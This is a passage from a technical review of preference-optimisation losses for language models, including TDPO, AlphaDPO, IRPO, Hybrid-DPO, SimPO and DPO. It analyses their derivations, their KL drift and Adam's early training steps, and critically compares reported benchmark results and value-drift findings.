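The normalising term cancels in DPO because both responses share a prompt, but here it depends on the text so far, which differs between the two responses, so it does not cancel. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting from each token's value $Q(s,z)$ the average value under the reference's next-token distribution. That average is $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so the subtraction leaves the log-ratio plus a KL divergence, both multiplied by $\beta$. In the earlier three-token example, the KL divergence adds 0.092 to each token's log-ratio, giving scores of +0.43, −0.31 and −0.60, which average to zero under the reference.

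Let $K_w$ and $K_l$ be the reference-first KL divergences summed along the winning and losing responses. Adding up the token scores gives

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - \beta(K_l - K_w)\big).$$

The first version of the loss, TDPO₁, is the negative logarithm of this expression with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$. Minimising it lowers $K_l$, as intended, but also raises $K_w$, which has the opposite sign. Zeng and colleagues preferred stable training to fast training, so in TDPO₂ they put a stop-gradient (sg) on $K_w$. The program then uses the current value of $K_w$ but treats it as a constant when computing the update. They also added a coefficient $\alpha$:

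$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO_2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - \alpha\beta\,(K_l - \mathrm{sg}[K_w])\big)\big].$$

Each update is a DPO update plus a term that pulls the policy back towards the reference in the contexts along the losing response. The same weight multiplies both parts. It rises when $K_l$ grows more than $K_w$ and shrinks as the policy learns the pair, so both parts weaken together. An online KL penalty has no such weight and keeps pulling the policy back for as long as it differs from the reference.

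Suppose the probabilities in each context could move independently, and the reference gives some token of the losing response a probability of $p$. After the two responses have diverged, DPO pushes that token's probability towards zero. The pull towards the reference stops the fall only if $\alpha$ is greater than $1/p$, and the probability then settles at $(\alpha p - 1)/(\alpha - 1)$. For $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5$ this is 0.375, so the policy barely learns to avoid the token. Zeng and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.5 for most experiments, which slows the fall but cannot stop it for any $p$.

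### What TDPO did to the curves

Zeng and colleagues compared the losses on IMDb film reviews, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Under DPO, the gap between the KL along losing responses and the KL along winning ones grew steadily. TDPO₂ kept this gap smaller, while TDPO₁ was less effective because it raises $K_w$. Both versions of TDPO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL, and TDPO₂ earned the most. They also tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. Higher values made the reward hard to improve, as the calculation would suggest.

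"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" suggests that DPO's reverse KL constraint, which favours concentrating on a few answers, may explain why KL divergence grows faster on losing responses than on winning ones. However, DPO's loss contains no such penalty. A simpler explanation is that DPO lowers the probability of losing tokens more than it raises the probability of winning ones.

A high KL along losing responses isn't necessarily harmful, since a trained policy should rarely write them, so the case for restraining it depends on what the policy generates. Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues, which are human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They measured the accuracy of the generated responses against the preferred ones, and entropy over 25 samples as an indicator of diversity.

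| Loss | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| DPO with a reference-first divergence | 54.7% | 4.7 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.7 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.9 |

TDPO₂ also beat DPO when GPT-4 compared their answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The entropy results support the idea that DPO narrows the output and that a KL term along losing responses can prevent this. The evidence that TDPO improves answers is weaker. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing loss based on token-level rewards, reports that TDPO performs very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

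### A margin that follows the log-ratios

AlphaDPO, the loss that Wu and colleagues propose, keeps SimPO's length-normalised scores but lets the margin vary with each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AlphaDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\gamma + \alpha M^*\big]\right)\right].$$

Here $M = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is DPO's implicit reward gap, and $M^*$ is $M$ standardised by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The coefficient $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in TDPO. Wu and colleagues used values of 0.05 to 0.2 for it.

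Because of the stop-gradient, the margin changes only the weight on a pair, and the gradient has the same direction as in SimPO. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.4 and $\alpha$ to 0.2 for one of the Llama models. With these settings, a pair whose current score gap is 0.4 gets a weight of 0.5 if $M$ is average for the data, 0.60 if $M$ is two standard deviations above average, and 0.40 if it is two below. AlphaDPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the policy has already separated well, relative to the reference. Wu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the policy's reward estimate is accurate for those pairs.

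They also present AlphaDPO as a way of controlling KL, based on a claim that its margin approximates TDPO's. To get from one to the other, they replace each full-vocabulary KL with a single log-ratio:

$$K(y) \approx \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The left side averages over every token the reference might write at each position, while the right side uses only the token in the dataset. The right side would be a noisy but unbiased estimate of the left if the reference had sampled each token. But the responses are in the dataset because one won and the other lost, and that selection is likely to bias the estimates for the two responses differently.

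In the three-token example, suppose the winning response is the first token and the losing response is the third. Both follow the same context, so $K_w$ and $K_l$ are equal and TDPO's margin is zero, while AlphaDPO's $M$ is $\beta(0.34 + 0.69) = 1.03\beta$. The same happens in longer responses at the first token where the two responses differ.

The approximation also leads to the absurd conclusion that TDPO₁ has almost nothing to learn from. TDPO₁ subtracts its margin from $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, which is $M$, so if the margin were also close to $M$, the result would be close to zero for any policy. The proof in the appendix also contains a sign error. It reverses the approximation and reaches $\beta(\Delta_l - \Delta_w)$, then rewrites this as its negative, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$.

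Even if the approximation were accurate, AlphaDPO would not restrain KL the way TDPO does, because TDPO₂ limits $K_l$ through the gradient of $K_l$, while AlphaDPO blocks all gradients through its margin.

### The claim that alpha = 1 gives DPO

Wu and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a dial between two existing losses, with SimPO at 0 and DPO at 1. They start from DPO and replace its reference with

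$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto U(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution that, in their reading, SimPO uses as its reference. Write $m$ for the policy's log-probability margin, $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference's. Before length normalisation and standardisation, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

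$$\beta m - \gamma - \alpha\beta\,(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) = (1-\alpha)\,\beta m + \alpha\beta\, m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \gamma.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy's term disappears. The loss then depends only on the reference, so training does not change the policy. In DPO, $m$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ have equal and opposite coefficients, which no finite $\alpha$ can produce. The formula approaches DPO only when $\alpha$ is a large negative number and $\beta$ shrinks to compensate.

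With the stop-gradient, training at $\alpha = 1$ does move the policy, but it still isn't DPO. The weight on a pair is fixed at $\sigma(\gamma - \beta m_{\mathrm{ref}})$ even after the policy has learned that pair, whereas DPO's weights shrink as the policy learns. This has little bearing on the experiments, where $\alpha$ never exceeds 0.2, but it means that AlphaDPO is SimPO with a different weighting of the pairs, not an interpolation between SimPO and DPO.

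The ablations show how much the results depend on the stop-gradient. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 setting used a stronger reward model to rank the training pairs than the original Llama-3-Instruct setting did.

| Version of the loss | Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0% | 19.0% |
| SimPO | 55.6% | 30.2% |
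| AlphaDPO | 58.7% | 32.3% |
| Without standardisation | 56.5% | 32.1% |
| With $\gamma = 0$ | 51.2% | 31.9% |
| Without the stop-gradient | 2.7% | 27.2% |
| Margin from the policy alone | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin from the reference alone | 56.3% | 28.6% |

Without the stop-gradient, the Llama model ended up far below its starting point. The algebra suggests this is partly because SimPO's term pushes the two responses apart while the margin, which has the opposite sign, now pushes them together. If we treat the mean and standard deviation used for standardising as constants, the margin's push is stronger whenever the standard deviation of the log-ratio gaps is below $\alpha/\beta$, which is 0.02 nats per token in both settings. All log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so the first updates would favour the losing responses. This can't be the full explanation, since the Mistral model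 had the same threshold and lost only five points.

The last two rows show that, on Llama, a margin that used the policy's own probabilities and no reference kept about half of AlphaDPO's gain over SimPO.

### KL and win rate as alpha rises

Wu and colleagues followed TDPO in plotting KL along winning and losing responses for SimPO and AlphaDPO. As $\alpha$ rose, AlphaDPO's curves stayed level with SimPO's or fell slightly below them. Together with the higher win rates, this is fair evidence that AlphaDPO's improvement did not come from more drift, but weak evidence that the new margin controls KL. The standardised term averages zero over the data, adding weight to some pairs and removing it from others, so one would expect the overall drift to stay about the same.

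They also measured win rates at four checkpoints with different amounts of divergence. AlphaDPO's win rate fell only modestly as KL grew, which they interpret as resistance to over-optimisation. These checkpoints can show that further drift did not help, but they can't separate the effect of drift from that of longer training, because both increase from one checkpoint to the next.

### How much of the gain survives a rerun

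*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrained AlphaDPO and SimPO as baselines for its own loss. The table compares the retrained models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with the original results.

| Setting | SimPO, Wu and colleagues | AlphaDPO, Wu and colleagues | SimPO, Jang and colleagues | AlphaDPO, Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 43.8% | 46.6% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
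| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 55.6% | 58.7% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 30.2% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| Mistral-Base | not tested | not tested | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.4% | 73.4% | not tested | not tested |

AlphaDPO led in all four settings in its paper, by an average of 2.25 points (the paper reports an average lead of 3 points over the best baseline). In the rerun, it led only on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2, by 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of a win rate was about 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO had the higher raw win rate in all four of Jang and colleagues' settings, with the largest gap on Llama-3-Instruct (33.8 to 23.1 percent).

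Differences in tuning could explain some of this. For AlphaDPO, Jang and colleagues searched $\gamma$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the same values that Wu and colleagues list for their own search. But the settings Wu and colleagues report for their final models include $\gamma$ values of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rerun could not have reproduced those configurations. The original comparison was also limited in its search for SimPO. The listed $\beta$ values stop at 8, although AlphaDPO used 10 on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 and Meng and colleagues had found that 10 worked well for SimPO on Llama.

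On Mistral-Instruct, Meng and colleagues measured a win rate of 19.1 percent for SimPO without length normalisation, while Wu and colleagues measured 30.5 percent. Since results for the same loss can differ by eleven points between laboratories, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

### A margin learned from the data

Jang and colleagues' loss, IRPO, takes its margin from a classifier. They suppose that the winning responses come from an unknown distribution $p_w$ and the losing ones from $p_l$, and start from the objective

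$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log p_l(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_w).$$

The policy should stay close to the source of the winning responses and avoid the text that the source of the losing ones would produce. The same steps that lead from the penalised objective to DPO then give a loss on the policy's log probabilities with the margin

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{p_w(y_w \mid x)}{p_l(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_w(y_l \mid x)}{p_l(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

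Neither distribution is available, but the margin depends only on their ratio. Jang and colleagues train a classifier to tell winning responses from losing ones and use its odds to estimate the ratio. If the classifier gives the winner an 80 percent chance of being a winning response and the loser a 30 percent chance, the odds are 4 and 0.43, and the margin is $\beta \log 9.3$, or about $2.2\beta$.

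The objective looks as if it had swapped the old reference for a better one, but most of the anchor cancels. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that is more typical of winning responses than of losing ones. Gibberish that is equally unlikely under both distributions has a ratio of one, so it is not penalized. Like SimPO's objective, IRPO's does not tie the policy to fluent text.

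Length normalisation also makes the learned margin very small. Dividing by 300 tokens at a $\beta$ of 2.5 reduces the example's margin to 0.019, while the fixed margins that Jang and colleagues tried for SimPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. Normalised IRPO should therefore behave much like SimPO with no margin. The results on Mistral-Base fit this. Normalised IRPO scored 17.8 percent there, close to the 16.8 that Meng and colleagues found for SimPO with $\gamma = 0$, and below the 21.8 of tuned SimPO. It also trailed SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct, but beat it on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 by 52.3 to 50.7 percent.

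IRPO's practical advantage is that it has no margin to tune. A single run takes 3.7 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 1.5 for SimPO, but Jang and colleagues put the full hyperparameter search at 11 hours for IRPO, 27 for SimPO and 48 for AlphaDPO.

They also tested how each loss affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's other abilities. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), predicting what a program does (CRUXEval) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The first row of the table gives the starting scores, and the other rows give the change in points after training with each loss.

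| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 62.4 | 78.1 | 6.9 | 38.8 | 10.9 |
| Change with DPO | −4.3 | −26.9 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Change with SimPO | −7.8 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −7.6 |
| Change with AlphaDPO | −25.4 | −24.9 | −1.1 | −7.5 | −6.8 |
| Change with IRPO | −2.3 | −23.5 | −1.8 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Change with length-normalised IRPO | −3.6 | −21.7 | −1.1 | −6.5 | −6.8 |

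Training with any of the losses lowered the model's GSM8K score by more than 20 points, whether or not the loss used the reference. The largest difference between the losses is on MMLU-Redux, where the score fell 25 points with AlphaDPO and 8 with SimPO. Jang and colleagues did not measure KL in these runs. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the model trained with AlphaDPO drifted no further from the reference than the one trained with SimPO, as measured on the responses in the dataset. If that was also true in Jang and colleagues' runs, KL curves would not have shown that AlphaDPO was lowering the score more.

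### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly or rightly

AlphaDPO's ablations also include a variant that reverses the sign of the reference's contribution, so that the margin is larger where the reference favours the loser. On Llama the sign made no difference. On Mistral-Instruct the reversed version scored more than 32 percent, compared with 28.6 for the version with DPO's sign. This is a hint that DPO uses the reference in the wrong direction on some pairs, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*.

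DPO's weight on a pair is $\sigma(-\beta(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which depends on how much the policy has improved on the reference, but generation uses only the policy's own probabilities. If the reference strongly favours the losing response, the policy can still favour it after DPO's weight has dropped. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's is −1, so the weight has fallen to 0.12 even though the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, the weight still starts at 0.5, and training keeps widening a margin that a loss without a reference would change little.

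To fix this, they ignore the reference when it is wrong by replacing $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in DPO's loss with $\max(0, m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and they call the result Hybrid-DPO. (They shorten this to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty on sampled responses.) The table shows the weights at a $\beta$ of 0.01 for two pairs, one that the reference gets wrong by 100 nats and one that it gets right by 100 nats. It lists them at the start of training and after the policy's margin has grown by 100 nats.

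| Reference's margin | Policy's margin | DPO | No reference | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −100 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +100 | +100 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| +100 | +200 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Hybrid-DPO always takes the larger of the other two weights, so for the same policy and $\beta$ it pushes at least as hard on every pair as DPO does. One would therefore expect it to drift further from the reference than DPO, although Yuan and colleagues say that keeping the reference on correctly ranked pairs preserves the policy's proximity to it. They tracked rankings, margins and win rates but not KL, so their experiments leave the question open.

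The problem Yuan and colleagues describe arises only when margins are large. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in their direct comparison, the pair in their example would have a weight of 0.495 and show no premature satisfaction. Margins of 100 nats do occur, but often because the responses differ in length, as in the earlier example of a 300-token winner whose total was 80 nats below that of a 200-token loser. They found that even a reference already trained with SimPO favoured the loser in about 45 percent of UltraFeedback pairs, but they computed these margins without dividing by length, so some of the supposed errors may just be longer winners. Ignoring the reference on such pairs restores the pressure towards length that SimPO would have without length normalisation. One result suggests this happens, as Hybrid-DPO's win rate on Mistral-Instruct falls from 47.9 percent to 38.9 percent when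 length is controlled.

### What the change achieved

The clearest test changes only the reference's margin. Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using identical settings. They also trained it using DPO with an added fine-tuning term on the winning responses. The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser.

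| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Hybrid-DPO's answers also beat DPO's in 55.9 percent of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that DPO's margin can hold back learning on pairs the reference gets wrong, but showing how much of the improvement comes from length would require a run with length-normalised margins.

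The main results come from a stronger version that adds a constant extra margin of 10 nats and uses a reference already trained with SimPO. This version had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO and SimPO in all four main settings.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
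| Llama-3-Base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO. On Llama, removing both additions lowers the average score by 4.2 points, about half of the 8.9-point lead over DPO. Most of that contribution comes from the SimPO-trained reference, which gives Hybrid-DPO an extra round of preference training that the baselines did not have. It also changes the meaning of a KL plot. When the reference in the loss is not the model from which training starts, the divergence between policy and reference is above zero before the first step, and it can fall while the policy moves away from its starting point.

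On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the average score rose above the starting model's in all four settings. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method maintains or improves performance on every task relative to the baselines. But in their own results, its accuracy on GSM8K fell below the starting model's in all four settings, from 74.8 to 70.3 percent on Llama-3-Instruct, and below DPO's in three. These losses are far smaller than the ones Jang and colleagues measured. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy by 1.3 points in Yuan and colleagues' tests and by 27 in Jang and colleagues', though the two groups used different evaluation software and prompts.

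Ignoring the reference is also risky when labels are unreliable. If a rater picked the worse response and the reference correctly favours the better one, DPO's weight on that pair drops early, which limits the effect of the error. Hybrid-DPO keeps pushing the policy until it prefers the worse response, a weakness that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

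## The first training steps and whether an early jump does harm

The advice that KL should rise smoothly is partly meant to prevent a sudden jump at the start of training, which could damage the model before it has learned much. At step zero the policy and the reference are the same model, so one can calculate exactly how strongly each loss pushes the policy to change.

### How hard each loss pushes at step zero

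In DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the first gradient with respect to each response's log probability has a factor of $\beta/2$. Kruzhilov (2026) checked this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The average size of the first gradient divided by $\beta$ stayed constant to within about 2 percent across a twentyfold range of $\beta$.

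SimPO's weight at step zero is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g$ is the winner's average log probability per token minus the loser's, both under the starting model. The table gives this weight and the resulting factor on a response's summed log probability.

| Loss and starting gap | Weight | Factor, 300 tokens | Factor, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
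| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, no gap | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, loser ahead by 0.5 nats per token | 0.88 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$, no gap | 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.095 |

On a 300-token response, SimPO with a $\beta$ of 2 multiplies the gradient by about the same factor as DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.01, and DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies it by ten times as much. SimPO's factor is larger on shorter responses, while DPO's stays the same.

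The losses also weight pairs differently in the first update. DPO gives every pair the same weight. With SimPO at a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3, a pair has a weight of almost 1 if the loser's log-probability is higher by 0.5 nats per token, and 0.12 if the winner's is higher by the same amount. SimPO's first steps at these settings therefore depend mostly on pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly.

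### Why the learning rate sets the size of the first step

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is the gradient times the learning rate, so a push ten times harder produces a step ten times larger. The Adam optimiser, which most preference training uses, instead moves each weight of the network by

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ a running average of its square and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by ten, and the step stays the same.

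On Adam's first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value, so nearly every weight moves up or down by the full learning rate. Changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales the first gradient, so two DPO runs with the same first batch take practically the same first step under Adam, whatever their $\beta$. SimPO's first step is the same size but in a different direction, because SimPO weights the pairs and tokens differently.

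Adam's constant $\epsilon$ limits this. In Kruzhilov's measurements, the average first gradient at a $\beta$ of 0.01 is about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, thousands of times larger than the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. At a very small $\beta$, the constant is no longer negligible, and training becomes slow under Adam too.

The first step is also unusually noisy, because Adam moves even a weight whose gradient is pure noise by the full learning rate. Once the running averages have settled, successive gradients partly cancel, and at Adam's default settings the same weight typically moves by about a quarter of the learning rate per step. Engineers therefore use a warm-up, raising the learning rate from near zero to its peak. A linear warm-up of 40 steps cuts the first step to a fortieth of its full size and roughly halves the sum of the learning rates over those 40 steps.

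Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradients but not a change in their size during the run. By default, its average of squared gradients spans roughly 1,000 steps, so in a 400-step run the large early gradients still count, and the updates shrink as the gradients do. $\beta$ therefore still affects the size of the updates, because the weights on the pairs fall sooner when it is high.

With SGD, $\beta$ affects the speed of training from the beginning, so lowering it can reduce drift, even though a smaller $\beta$ usually allows more. Kruzhilov trained with SGD on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, using five random seeds. The final KL was 0.83 nats per token at a $\beta$ of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, as expected from DPO's loss. But at the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy hardly moved from the reference because the gradients were too weak.

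The run with a $\beta$ of 0.01 drifted from the reference faster at first but ended closer to it, because the run with a $\beta$ of 0.002 overtook it after the third epoch. Early KL can therefore be a poor guide to final KL.

The loss curve can't replace a measurement of KL, because DPO's loss depends only on $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios. A gap of 100 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a gap of 10 nats at a $\beta$ of 0.1 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL differed severalfold.

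### A KL penalty gives no resistance at the reference

It might seem that a strong KL penalty would prevent a jump in the first steps. The penalty's gradient shows why it cannot prevent the first one. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

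(A further term averages to zero, as it did for the penalised reward.) At the reference, every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty's gradient is zero for any $\beta$ and the first update is the same with or without the penalty.

After that the penalty resists in proportion to the drift, like the spring in the simplified model of online training. For example, two responses might be equally likely under the reference, with rewards that differ by 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.05. Once the log-odds between them have moved by 0.1, the penalty's pull is 0.5 percent as strong as the reward's push. The two balance only when the log-odds have moved by 20. A larger $\beta$ pulls the policy back sooner after a jump, but only the learning rate and the warm-up can make the first step smaller. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used is slower still, because it raises $\beta$ gradually and only after the KL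 has passed its target.

Because of the zero gradient, the KL divergence at first grows with the square of the movement, whereas a log-ratio grows in proportion to it. In the two-response example, moving the log-odds by 0.1 gives the better response a log-ratio of 0.049 and a KL of 0.00125 nats. Moving them by 0.2 roughly doubles the log-ratio, to 0.095, and quadruples the KL, to 0.005. A mean log-ratio on winning responses can therefore show the first steps well before the true KL does.

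A linear warm-up exaggerates the curvature. If the steps point the same way, the distance grows with the square of the step number and the KL with its fourth power, so halfway through the warm-up the KL would be a sixteenth of its value at the end. An ordinary warm-up can therefore produce a curve that lies flat and then climbs steeply.

Some programs implement the penalty incorrectly, so it doesn't restrain the policy even after the policy has moved. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced the problem to code that estimates the KL from sampled responses and then differentiates the estimate as part of the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains the error by splitting the KL gradient into two parts, one from the change in the log-ratios and one from the change in which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the estimate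 captures only the first part, and adding the estimate to the reward captures the second.

Differentiating the plain log-ratio gives a gradient that averages to zero whatever the policy, so the penalty adds only noise. When Tang and Munos tried to minimise a KL divergence this way in a small test problem, the divergence rose. Differentiating Schulman's estimator does pull the policy back, but it follows the gradient of the reference-first KL. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the correct gradient, although half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL. In Tang and Munos's experiments with language models, the correct gradient made a significant difference when the KL was large.

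### Drift over the first 400 steps

Few papers publish KL on sampled responses at several points in a DPO run. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports it every 100 steps for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft chat model, at two values of $\beta$. The paper also tests its own loss, DRDO, which has no reference policy. DRDO trains the policy to match a reward model's score differences while separating preferred responses from rejected ones. An exponent controls how much the loss concentrates on pairs that the policy does not yet rank confidently.

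The table gives KL in nats per token, averaged over responses to 40 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of responses after step 400 that a reward model scored higher than the starting model's responses.

| Loss | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 77.5% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 67.5% |
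| DRDO, exponent 1 | 0.82 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 75.0% |
| DRDO, exponent 2 | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 82.5% |
| DRDO, exponent 5 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 60.0% |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the first 100 steps account for 86 percent of the drift at step 400. At 0.01 they account for 47 percent, and the KL is still climbing at the end. This is consistent with Adam, under which the two runs should start alike and then separate as the weights fall at the higher $\beta$. They have already separated by step 100, and there are no earlier measurements, so the table cannot show whether the initial rise was smooth or happened within a few steps.

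The drift is large for such short runs. At 0.38 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 76 nats. One reason may be the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, about 17 times the rate at which Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with SimPO. Nath and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens, which makes the most likely tokens appear more often than they would under the policy's own probabilities. The averages may therefore differ from the true KL.

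A steep rise in KL did not coincide with poor results here. In the DRDO run with an exponent of 2, KL more than tripled between steps 100 and 200, and the win rate was the highest. The run with an exponent of 5 stayed far closer to the reference and had the lowest win rate. But with 40 prompts, a difference of ten percentage points is four responses, about one standard error, so the table is better evidence of how KL changed during training than of how it affected quality.

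### When expressed opinions change

KL does not show which behaviour has changed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead tracked the opinions that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed during training. They compiled 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue.

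They trained the models with PPO, DPO and SimPO for three epochs. For each stance, they recorded how much its average probability changed from the start to the end of training. They also recorded the share of training steps that passed before the probability came within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. The table gives the largest change on each topic after training on UltraFeedback, followed by the corresponding share of steps.

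| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05, at 21% | 0.13, at 28% | 0.11, at 28% |
| Immigration | 0.11, at 21% | 0.12, at 28% | 0.18, at 28% |
| Climate change | 0.20, at 21% | 0.10, at 28% | 0.27, at 42% |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal and say that DPO caused slightly more change than the other two methods. But in this table, SimPO caused the largest change on two of the three topics, and a shift of 0.27 in the probability of supporting climate action is not small.

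Most changes were nearly complete within the first epoch, but the timing measure is biased towards early times. When a change is small compared with its confidence interval, the probability may already be within the interval of its extreme value near the start of training. The times for DPO and SimPO are also mostly multiples of 14 percent, which suggests about seven checkpoints per run. Over three epochs, these checkpoints would be more than two-fifths of an epoch apart, so the results give no information about the first few dozen steps.

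The preference data limited these shifts more than the choice of loss did. In UltraFeedback, the winner and the loser usually express similar opinions and differ in style, so a policy trained on it can reach a high KL by changing its style while its opinions stay the same. To get pairs that differ in opinion, Bhatia and colleagues wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting response won, DPO raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53 in Llama-3-3B, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty.

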